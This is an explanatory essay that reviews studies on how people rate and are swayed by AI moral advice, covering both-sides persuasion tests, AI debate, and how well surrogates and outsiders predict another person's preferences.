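The first step is to ask raters what the husband should do before they see any advice, because the advice may change their minds. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared people's initial moral judgments with what they decided after an AI or a group had disagreed with them, and one participant recalled that the AI "led me to think as if it were murder". However, people may defend a verdict more firmly once they have stated it. Researchers could collect the verdicts a week before showing the advice, or ask only a random half of the raters and check whether the two halves score the advice differently.

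Once researchers have recorded the raters' verdicts, they can calculate results for each camp separately and average them with equal weight. In the 70/80 example, the answer recommending confession gets 80% of the choices from people who favour confession and 20% from people who favour silence. The average is 50%, which correctly reflects that neither answer is better reasoned. If that answer really were better, the figures might be 85% and 35%. Pooling all the raters would then give it 70% of the choices, while equal weighting would give it 60%. This method works only if the two camps are equally attached to their verdicts. If the people who favour silence are less attached to theirs, the answer recommending confession will still look better than it is.

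Ratings from people who reject the advice's conclusion are worth reporting separately. If someone who thinks the husband should keep quiet gives a 6 to advice to confess, the score can't be due to their agreeing with it.

A more thorough design would vary the verdict and the quality of the reasoning independently. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Critical or Compliant?*. For each of 400 moral scenarios, made up of a picture and a short text, they prepared one AI judgment calling the behaviour acceptable and another calling it unacceptable. They put a mistake in some of the AI's explanations and left the rest sound. Each of 800 people saw one judgment with its explanation and said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar ones.

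| Explanation | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Leaves out a key step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82, and Park and colleagues conclude that people often equate the two regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Their figures support a weaker claim, that people penalized bad reasoning when it was easy to see. Contradictions and inventions lowered trust by about a point, but six in ten people missed omissions, which lowered trust by only 0.37. GPT-4 did not mention the husband's invented job, and raters seem least likely to penalize omissions like this.

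Park and colleagues didn't ask for participants' own verdicts beforehand, so a low agreement score might mean that someone had rejected the judgment from the start, or that a bad explanation had made them agree with it less. The second must have happened fairly often, because agreement fell by up to 0.8 points when the explanations got worse, even though the mix of verdicts was the same.

Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, measured prior beliefs. In three experiments with a total of 804 people, an AI system flagged possible prejudice, for instance in a loan manager who had turned down unusually many same-sex couples. People trusted the AI more, thought it fairer and were more willing to act on its finding when the finding suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for their general attitude to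 AI. But the system only reported a statistical pattern, so participants had no reasoning to judge. The scenarios also involved accusations rather than requests for advice. None of the comparisons between models and newspaper columnists, including the one by Meincke and colleagues, reports what raters thought about a letter before they read the replies.

Researchers could also ask each rater for the strongest objection to the advice before asking for a score. There is some evidence that this sort of exercise helps. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with extra instructions. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little, but asking them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias. A rater who favours confession might well notice the missing job if asked to find something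 wrong with GPT-4's reply. If scores from people who share its verdict then fell, that would suggest their agreement had kept them from noticing the fault.

### When judging by agreement is reasonable

It can be rational to judge advisers by whether you agree with them. If a doctor tells you that smoking is harmless, you should trust that doctor less, because you have good reasons to believe otherwise. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro similarly argued in 2006 that readers who can't check a newspaper's quality directly should think better of it when its reports fit what they already have reason to believe.

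Suppose a rater correctly judges what the advice-seeker would endorse 80% of the time. The adviser is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 50% of the time. If the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, the rater will agree with a good adviser 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and with a poor one 50% of the time. One agreement should therefore raise the rater's confidence that the adviser is good from 50% to about 60%, and one disagreement should lower it to about 34%. If the rater's own verdicts were no better than coin flips, agreement would provide no evidence of whether the adviser is good.

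This doesn't excuse everything people do, since someone's politics don't indicate their skill with shapes. Marks and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on financial assets, in which people gave others considerable credit for correct judgments when they had agreed with them, but hardly any when they had disagreed. Once the outcome is known, correct judgments deserve equal credit in both cases.

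Even when the rater is reasonable, researchers may learn less from the rating than they think. If agreement drives the scores, a panel's approval of advice to confess mostly shows that the panel already favoured confession, and reveals very little about GPT-4. Researchers could have learned the panel's view by sending it the letter without any advice.

Such a poll could still be a reasonable proxy for endorsement if the raters know the facts that matter and would weigh them as the advice-seeker does. The letter about moving unattended beach gear may be such a case. The right answer probably doesn't depend on much that only the writer knows, and most people have a similar sense of what is fair on a beach. If so, a rater's own verdict predicts the writer's fairly well, and so does a rating based on it.

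The defence fails when the advice-seeker's values differ from the raters'. Suppose the husband values loyalty to his family more than most people do and, after long thought, would side with the 30% who favour silence. In the 70/80 example, raters choose the answer he would endorse only 38% of the time. If the two answers started out equally likely to be the one he would endorse, a rater's choice of either lowers its chance from 50% to 38%. A majority of 101 independent raters would pick the wrong answer for him about 99% of the time. The raters needn't have made any mistake, because each may have excellent reasons for confessing in their own marriage. Raters who share his priorities would choose his answer 80% of the time, but to count only their votes, researchers would first have to learn his priorities.

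## Arguing both sides to separate correctness from persuasiveness

Some raters have no firm opinion about the husband's secret until they read the advice. If GPT-4's reply convinces them that he should confess, they will probably rate it highly, whether it was right or only well argued. To tell these apart, researchers can have the same source argue the opposite case to other people. If GPT-4 can persuade as many readers to favor silence as confession, its success in arguing for confession isn't evidence that he should confess.

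### The arithmetic of a both-sides test

In a *both-sides test*, researchers first ask people how strongly they support a conclusion A, say from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to read a case for or against A, and ask the same question again. The same source writes both cases, at the same length and with the same effort.

Suppose that support for confession rises by 14 points among people who read the case for it and falls by 12 among people who read the case against it. Let p be the part of the change that is the same whichever side the source argues, and t the part that favours A. Then

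change after the case for A = p + t = 14

change after the case against A = −p + t = −12

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving gives p = 13. Adding the two lines and halving gives t = 1. The source can shift opinion by about 13 points in either direction, while confession has an advantage of only 1 point. Researchers who tested only the case for confession would have seen a rise of 14 points and might have attributed all of it to the merits of confessing.

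With 100 people in each group, and individual changes that have a standard deviation of 25 points, both p and t have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. That is more than precise enough to show that p isn't zero, but t, the smaller number, could be anything from −2.5 to 4.5. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,200 people in each group.

t also includes anything else that moves both groups the same way. For example, people may lean further towards confession just because they have thought about the letter for longer. A third group that answers twice without reading an argument would show whether this happens. If that group's support for confession rose by 1 point, confession would have no advantage left.

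### Moral judgments that moved in both directions

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in various wordings, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, without being told to argue both sides. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged either the trolley problem or the footbridge version.

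The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas and reversed the majority verdict in the footbridge dilemma. Attributing it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor" made little difference. Yet 80% of participants said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice. The judgments they said they would have made without it also varied with the advice they had read, so they evidently couldn't discount its influence. They were a little more realistic about other participants, estimating that 67% would have judged the same way without advice.

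Krügel and colleagues did not ask for opinions before giving the advice or include a group that got no advice. The gap between the two groups after the advice equals 2p, so halving it gives p, but we cannot find t without knowing where opinion started. The analysis also covers only the 767 people who correctly identified both the advice and its source afterwards. The researchers planned this exclusion in advance, but people who remember which side the advice took may be the ones it influenced most, in which case the estimate of p is too high.

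Two experiments published in 2026 measured participants' opinions before the conversations and again two weeks after them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from overall consequences (utilitarianism). The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with a randomly assigned version, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

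Each version strengthened the tendency it had argued for. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. The abstract describes "only slight decay", although the difference in attachment to rules had shrunk by about two-fifths.

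We can't put these figures into the formula, because the researchers scored the two tendencies separately and a person can become more attached to both. Neither version significantly weakened the tendency it argued against. Participants may have gained a new consideration without losing an old one, which is a milder influence than talking someone out of a belief.

Lyu and colleagues see the lasting change as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. Some may instead have remembered their earlier answers, since the dilemmas were the same each time. Even a real and lasting change of mind is not reflective endorsement. If an adviser told the husband that confession always saves a marriage, he might still believe it two weeks later only because nobody had corrected it. To find out whether he endorsed the advice, someone would have to tell him that the claim was unfounded, or show him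 the best case for silence, and see whether he kept his view. Researchers could run a similar check on participants in this experiment by telling them that chance had decided which version they talked to and that the other version had moved people the other way, which would give them a reason to reconsider.

In the other experiment, from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about another four with a control chatbot. The table gives average ratings for the 26 people whom the first chatbot urged to be stricter about some acts and more lenient about others.

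| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Control chatbot | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

However, the chatbot chose which side to argue based on each person's first rating, arguing for a stricter view when it was below 5 and a more lenient one when it was above 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate again. If ratings average about 6, and two ratings of the same act by the same person have a correlation of 0.7, a 3.2 would become about 4 and a 7.5 about 7.1 without any persuasion. The control average wouldn't show this drift, because it combines high and low ratings that would move in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction at random would have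 been more convincing.

### Ratings as a detector of influence

Participants also rated how likeable and how convincing they found each chatbot, and the two chatbots' ratings did not differ significantly. If one of them did change people's judgments, no one could have told which from these ratings alone. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence. That slightly overstates the evidence, because with 53 people the true difference in liking could be as large as half a standard deviation, and nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. But the result suggests that a panel could be content with an adviser that had just shifted its members' views.

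Advice that people dislike can influence them more than advice they like. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote one piece of advice for the generous option and one for the selfish option. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the generous advice 78.9 out of 100 on average, and the selfish advice 39.2.

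In the second experiment, 490 people gave their opinions before and after reading the advice, on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous). Beforehand, they had asked the adviser about other problems. For some participants, the researchers had instructed it to be useless, and it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants to a person whose teammates weren't doing their share. The published statistical model implies the changes in the table below, and the last two columns apply the both-sides formula to them.

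| Adviser's earlier advice | Change after generous advice | Change after selfish advice | Same for either side (p) | Favouring generosity (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 | 11.9 | −5.7 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 | 14.5 | −3.1 |

The selfish advice moved people further, although in this experiment too they thought less of an adviser that gave it. The useless adviser was rated much lower than the useful one but was about as persuasive. People facing these dilemmas start out leaning towards generosity, at around 25 in the third experiment, and so have much more room to move down the scale than up, which is why the negative values of t don't show that selfishness is right.

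### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

If people weigh the arguments in advice, they should be less willing to follow advice that is badly argued. In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice about selling a laptop, in one of three forms. The first gave sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. The second recommended the sale and restated the situation to fill the same space. The third claimed that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

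Sensible reasons moved people no further than the recommendation alone. Absurd reasons backfired, making people about 7 points more generous than before. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalized chatbots, cites this experiment as evidence that people don't adopt AI advice blindly.

The evidence supports that, but not much more. Fortune-telling squirrels are easy to notice, but the flaw in GPT-4's reply to the husband is that it leaves out the invented job, and most people in Park, Deng and colleagues' experiment on flawed explanations failed to notice an omission. Landes and colleagues themselves think that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it, and they warn that they had not predicted the backfire. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), a follow-up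 to the trolley experiment, likewise found that people followed a recommendation as readily without an argument as with one. The same was true when the advice was attributed to a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that any advice offers people "a cheap way to escape from a moral dilemma".

So p may measure deference more than skill in arguing. Researchers could check this by adding two groups that get a recommendation without arguments, one group for each side. If those groups also moved by 13 points, the arguments would have contributed nothing.

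In the laptop experiment, people rated the adviser with sensible reasons higher than the one with none, and agreed more that it had backed up its recommendation well. They apparently noticed the difference in reasoning, even though it didn't affect how far their opinions moved. A rating can therefore contain information about reasons that a before-and-after measure of opinion doesn't capture.

### Questions that have a right answer

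On factual questions, researchers know which side is true, so t measures how much the truth helps. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an assistant, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it.

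By the fifth conversation, people had learned little about the assistant. In that conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer and was right half the time. It persuaded 89% of people when it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and 90% when it had been right in all four. In another experiment, the researchers revealed the correct answer after every conversation, and the figures were 61% and 95%.

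Ratings of the assistant also depended on this feedback. With feedback, people rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-right one 4.1. Without it, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.5, not a significant difference, although people suspected the always-wrong assistant of more errors. The husband can't get that kind of feedback on moral advice, at least not promptly.

Jones and colleagues also compared success rates for true and false answers, using conversations in which the assistant's track record could not distort the comparison. The table shows how many people who disagreed with the answer at first later accepted it. In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants.

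| Who argued | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Average | Half the difference (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all four experiments | 81% | 71% | 76 | 5 |
| AI, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 70.5 | 7.5 |
| Human, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 49 | 16 |

Persuasion doesn't account for all of the average, because some people who were unsure would have changed their answer anyway. Arguing for the true answer seems to help human advisers more than AI ones, perhaps because people struggle to defend a false answer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI advisers were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and newer models might be better at defending either side.

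True corrections had a larger advantage over false ones when people were more confident in their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that someone who was 90% confident was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true correction than a false one. For someone who was 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Nearly all of the advantage came from people who were confident, correct, and kept their answer. This is discouraging for moral advice, since people mostly ask for it when they are unsure.

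Researchers can also put both arguments to the same person, as in a debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended the method to disputed factual claims. Judges first recorded a verdict on each claim and their confidence in it. Two GPT-4o debaters, one on each side, then helped them more than a single GPT-4o consultant assigned to one side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reported that people revise mistaken judgments after a debate, while weaker AI judges fail to. The instructions may explain part of that failure, since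 the researchers gave some AI judges a prior belief and told them they must take it into account.

A debate would help the husband too. If he reads a strong case for silence next to GPT-4's case for confession and still wants to confess, that is better evidence that he endorses the advice than if he had read GPT-4's reply alone. Debate leads to the right answer on factual questions because the false side is usually harder to defend, but a skilled debater could probably defend either side of the husband's question well.

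### What equal and unequal results mean

If a both-sides test on the husband's letter gave confession a 6-point advantage, there would be at least three possible explanations besides confession being the better choice.

Prior opinion can make one side seem to have the advantage, as with the laptop. Suppose 80% of readers favour confession at the start. The case for confession raises this to 90%, and the case for silence lowers it to 64%. In percentage points the changes are +10 and −16, so p is 13 and t is −3, and silence seems to have the advantage. But the odds in favour of confession started at 4 to 1, and the case for confession multiplied them by 2.25 while the case for silence divided them by 2.25, so the arguments were equally effective when measured in odds. Researchers should therefore report results on both scales when opinion starts out lopsided.

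People may also accept advice more readily when it suits them. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) found that people followed AI-generated advice when it encouraged dishonesty but not when it encouraged honesty, perhaps because the dishonest advice gave them an excuse. In Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ChatGPT's advice influenced several kinds of decision but had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. A one-sided result can therefore reflect what people want or would have done anyway.

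The third possibility is that the source argued one side better. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where it had the right answer. Without the conversations in which it gave up, the overall advantage for truth fell just short of statistical significance. If a model can't keep defending a claim about physics, that is some evidence that the claim is false. But if it argued half-heartedly for the husband's silence, that might be because its developers had trained it to favour honesty. Asking someone who sincerely favours silence to write that case would help to rule this out.

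An equal result is also easy to misread. It shows that approval based on persuasion doesn't favour either conclusion, but one conclusion may still be better, even if readers can't tell which. Both may also be reasonable. If the husband could accept either decision, raters who approve of both replies aren't mistaken.

Raters may also care more about reasons than about conclusions, and a simple both-sides test can't detect this because the reasons change along with the side. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasons and the side separately. In one of its eight dilemmas, someone has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. An adviser could recommend the promotion to advance the person's career or because the extra money would help the family, and could recommend family time for either kind of reason too.

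The 121 participants first completed a questionnaire about their values, which the researchers used to predict which decision and reasons would suit each of them. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices), ahead of the adviser that matched on both (about 31%) and the one that matched only on the decision (29%). The questionnaire is an imperfect guide to what people would decide, so some may have agreed with the supposedly opposite decision. Still, these results suggest that approval doesn't always depend on hearing the expected verdict, and that people may want an adviser to challenge them while taking their priorities seriously.

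### Models that argue better without judging better

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They had Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, write competing arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded the arguments that the same model preferred when acting as judge. Before training, when the judge had a stable preference between two arguments that people had also rated, it agreed with them 78.5% of the time, so the reward was a fair stand-in for human approval of arguments.

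| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Rewarding the model for arguments that won approval made it more decisive, and it used words like "must" and "should" far more often. But it was no better at resisting the storyteller's point of view and slightly worse at interpreting fables. This is a reason for caution about using approval of arguments as a reward, though a larger model might have gained more from the same training.

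Advice can also depend on how someone words the question. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder on four models, including GPT-4o. The models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question without changing its logic could reverse their recommendation. People did not show this pattern. One version of Llama 3.1 that its developer had fine-tuned as a chatbot had the bias, but the version without that training did not. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known dilemmas in ethics also changed between versions, becoming more utilitarian.

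Maier told Dolan that users' ratings are not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees only the answer "no" to "Should I tell my spouse?" cannot know that "Should I keep this to myself?" would also have got a "no".

Researchers could run a both-sides test on the adviser by presenting the same conflict from each party's point of view, as in the test behind the third row of the table. For the trust-fund letter, they would write a second version in which the spouse has discovered the money and asks whether the secrecy was wrong. Suppose GPT-4 told the husband his silence was understandable and told the spouse it was a betrayal. Two panels that each read only one reply might both give a rating of 6 out of 7, and neither would know that GPT-4 had sided with whoever was asking.

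## How well third parties judge on another person's behalf

In the second Wharton experiment, Meincke and colleagues told participants, "Put yourself into the shoes of the reader who submitted this question." Participants who saw both replies then said which was more useful to that reader. This method lets strangers answer for people the researchers couldn't reach, but it works only if one person can tell what another would accept. The advice experiments didn't test whether people can. Medical researchers have measured this for decades, and newer measurements come from chatbot users.

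### What imagining can supply

A rater who imagines being the trust-fund husband has only the facts in his letter and what the rater already knows about marriage and money. The rater can notice that GPT-4's reply doesn't address the invented job, but can't know how the man's spouse took the last unwelcome surprise or what he has promised his family. The rater's own marriage also isn't at stake. Terwiesch and Meincke's online raters had a median age of 34, and one of the letters came from a retired woman in her 70s whose husband refuses to discuss retiring. A 34-year-old can understand her letter but has to guess what her marriage is like.

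Raters can also take the instruction in two ways. Some will ask what they would do if they had the husband's problem, and others will ask what he would find useful, given who he is. These questions can have different answers when the rater is unlike the husband.

Trying harder to imagine another person's perspective doesn't seem to help people judge what that person feels or prefers. In 2018 Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley published 25 experiments on such judgments. Telling participants to take the other person's perspective made them no more accurate, and if anything slightly less, though it sometimes made them more confident. Talking to the other person did make them more accurate.

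### Relatives who predict patients' choices

When a patient can't communicate, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, a relative or someone the patient has chosen, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to patients who can still answer and ask whether they would want a treatment such as resuscitation. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer.

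In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin.

Part of the reason is that people project their own wishes. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted. Projection isn't a bad strategy if the two people are alike. But suppose that 80% of people want a treatment, and that a surrogate's wishes are unrelated to the patient's. A surrogate who simply projects will be right with probability

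0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

whereas one who always gave the commoner answer would be right 80% of the time. (That the first figure equals the one from the 16 studies is a coincidence, since those studies covered scenarios with all sorts of majorities.)

A later paper on stroke with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, provides real data for this comparison. It covers 200 pairs and four choices, each involving tPA, a drug that dissolves clots.

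| Choice | Surrogates' accuracy | Accuracy of always giving patients' commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| tPA or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| tPA or an adaptive randomised trial | 49% | 58% |

Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall, but on every choice they did worse than giving the same fixed answer for every patient. After correction for chance, their agreement with patients was close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.18. Surrogates can therefore have high accuracy simply because nearly everyone wants the same thing.

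The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict better after talking to the patient. The 16 pooled studies showed no benefit from earlier discussion. In a 2001 trial of 401 older patients, Peter Ditto and colleagues had some patients write down their wishes and had some of these also discuss them with their surrogates. Neither step improved the surrogates' predictions. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. The 1994 result may only mean that couples who talk about dying are closer to begin with. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, discussion seems only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they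 don't know. If so, it makes them more confident but no more accurate, as imagining did in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues.

Surrogates may also be judging what would be good for the patient rather than predicting what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, and a review in which relatives predicted better when researchers told them to decide as the patient would. Raters of moral advice could easily do the same, since the Wharton instruction leaves unclear whether "useful to the reader" means what the husband would accept or what would be good for him.

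No surrogate could predict patients' wishes with 100% accuracy, because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Still, the surrogates are spouses and children who have known the patient for years, so they have more information about the person they are judging for than the Wharton raters, who had only one letter.

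### Predictors built from other people's preferences

A large enough group of strangers may do no worse than relatives. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a crude rule based on opinion polls. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they won't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier than those in the full review.

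The rule uses no information about the patient except the medical situation. In one of the surveys behind it, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A prediction based on that survey is wrong for one person in four, and the survey provides no way to identify those people.

A panel that rates moral advice resembles this rule, at least if panellists report what they themselves would accept. When nearly everyone wants the same thing, the panel's majority could predict what the husband wants as well as his own sister could. But if he is in the minority, a larger panel won't help, and professional training may not either. Shalowitz and colleagues note that several studies found physicians even less accurate than surrogates at predicting what patients want.

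Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal, the *patient preference predictor*, in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that large surveys would record people's age, religion, education, values and treatment preferences, and a statistical model would then estimate what a particular patient was likely to want. Starke, Jox and colleagues built such a model from data on 1,811 Swiss adults for *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It predicted whether people would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than their partners did. Comparing this with the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer would help show how much the model had learned about individuals.

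Some critics object even to accurate predictions of this sort, arguing that a patient's treatment should reflect that patient's own values, not correlations with age or race. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises this objection, which also applies to advice. The husband might reasonably want to know why an answer suits him, and he couldn't justify it to his spouse by saying that most men of 44 liked it.

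### Models of one particular person

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed meeting that objection by training a language model on material by or about the individual patient. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. They support the idea by citing a study in which models personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy.

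The 85% figure comes from a 2024 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had language models imitate them. On survey questions, the models gave the same answers as the people they were imitating about 69% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the people repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, and 69 is 85% of 81. The models did well relative to people's own consistency, but they still got almost a third of the answers wrong.

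Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*) had 15 people train a GPT-4o agent to make resuscitation decisions for them in five scenarios. The participants agreed with 65 of its 75 decisions (86.7%). But two scenarios described fairly good prospects and three described advanced decline, so a rule like the one from 2007 might have done nearly as well.

The most encouraging result for predicting an individual's moral choices comes from a small neural network. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well models could predict which patient a person would choose to receive a kidney. The network, fitted to 20 of the person's earlier choices, was 82% accurate when people had to pick a patient and 76% accurate when they could also decline to decide. Showing language models the same 20 choices hardly improved their predictions. A person's moral priorities can evidently be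 learned from a short list of choices, at least when the cases differ in a few known ways. The husband could answer 20 questions about secrets, money and family in a few minutes, and his answers would reveal more about his priorities than ratings from a thousand strangers.

Earp and colleagues concede that predictions about incapacitated patients are hard to check, because the patient may die or may recover as a changed person. This problem is mostly solvable for living letter-writers. Earp and colleagues also cite Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a model could draft a person's advance directive (written instructions for future care) for that person to correct while still able to. A similar approach would work for advice. A model would predict which considerations matter most to the husband, and he would cross out the ones it got wrong.

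### Outsiders who judge other people's chatbot conversations

AI developers often have outsiders rate other people's chatbot conversations. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) compared such ratings with the users' own. People chatted with a model about an emotional experience or an encyclopedia topic and rated how much they liked the conversation. Three outsiders then rated the transcript "as if they were the users", which is close to the Wharton instruction.

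The outsiders' average rating of a conversation correlated with the user's at 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the informational ones. With only 50 and 46 conversations, the true correlations could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.40 and from 0.07 to 0.58, so we can't be sure that emotional conversations are harder to judge. The outsiders also disagreed a good deal with one another, so the average of a larger panel would probably have correlated somewhat better with the users' ratings. In the emotional conversations, the outsiders' ratings averaged 3.50 out of 5 and the users' averaged 3.47, so outsiders can apparently judge how much users like a chatbot on average even when they have little idea which users liked it.

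*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' own satisfaction ratings with those of three outside raters. When two raters agreed and one dissented, the user agreed with the dissenter in 37% of conversations. Picking one of the three raters at random would select the dissenter 33% of the time.

Matching raters to users by background helps a little. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people labelled the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, and strangers then tried to identify them. Both missed and wrongly attributed emotions lowered the score, and 1 was perfect. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the poster scored 0.32, and other strangers scored 0.28. Language models scored 0.40, mainly because they missed fewer emotions. A panel of men in their forties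 would probably judge only slightly better for the husband than a mixed panel would.

### Advising others and choosing for oneself

Even a rater exactly like the husband might give advice that the rater wouldn't follow. In 1999 Laura Kray and Richard Gonzalez compared what people chose for themselves with what they advised others to do, for instance when one job paid better and another was more satisfying. Advisers concentrated on whichever consideration seemed most important, while people choosing for themselves spread their attention more evenly. In the husband's case that consideration is honesty, so raters may favour confession more strongly as advisers than they would in his position, where they would also weigh the family's anger and the embarrassment about the job.

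Doctors show a similar gap. In 2011 Peter Ubel and colleagues described two operations for colon cancer to physicians, one with a higher risk of death and the other with a higher risk of lasting complications. Of the physicians asked to imagine being the patient, 38% chose the deadlier operation, but only 24% of those advising a patient recommended it. It isn't obvious which group judged better. Imagining the complications may have frightened the first group into a mistake, or the second group may not have fully grasped what living with them would be like.

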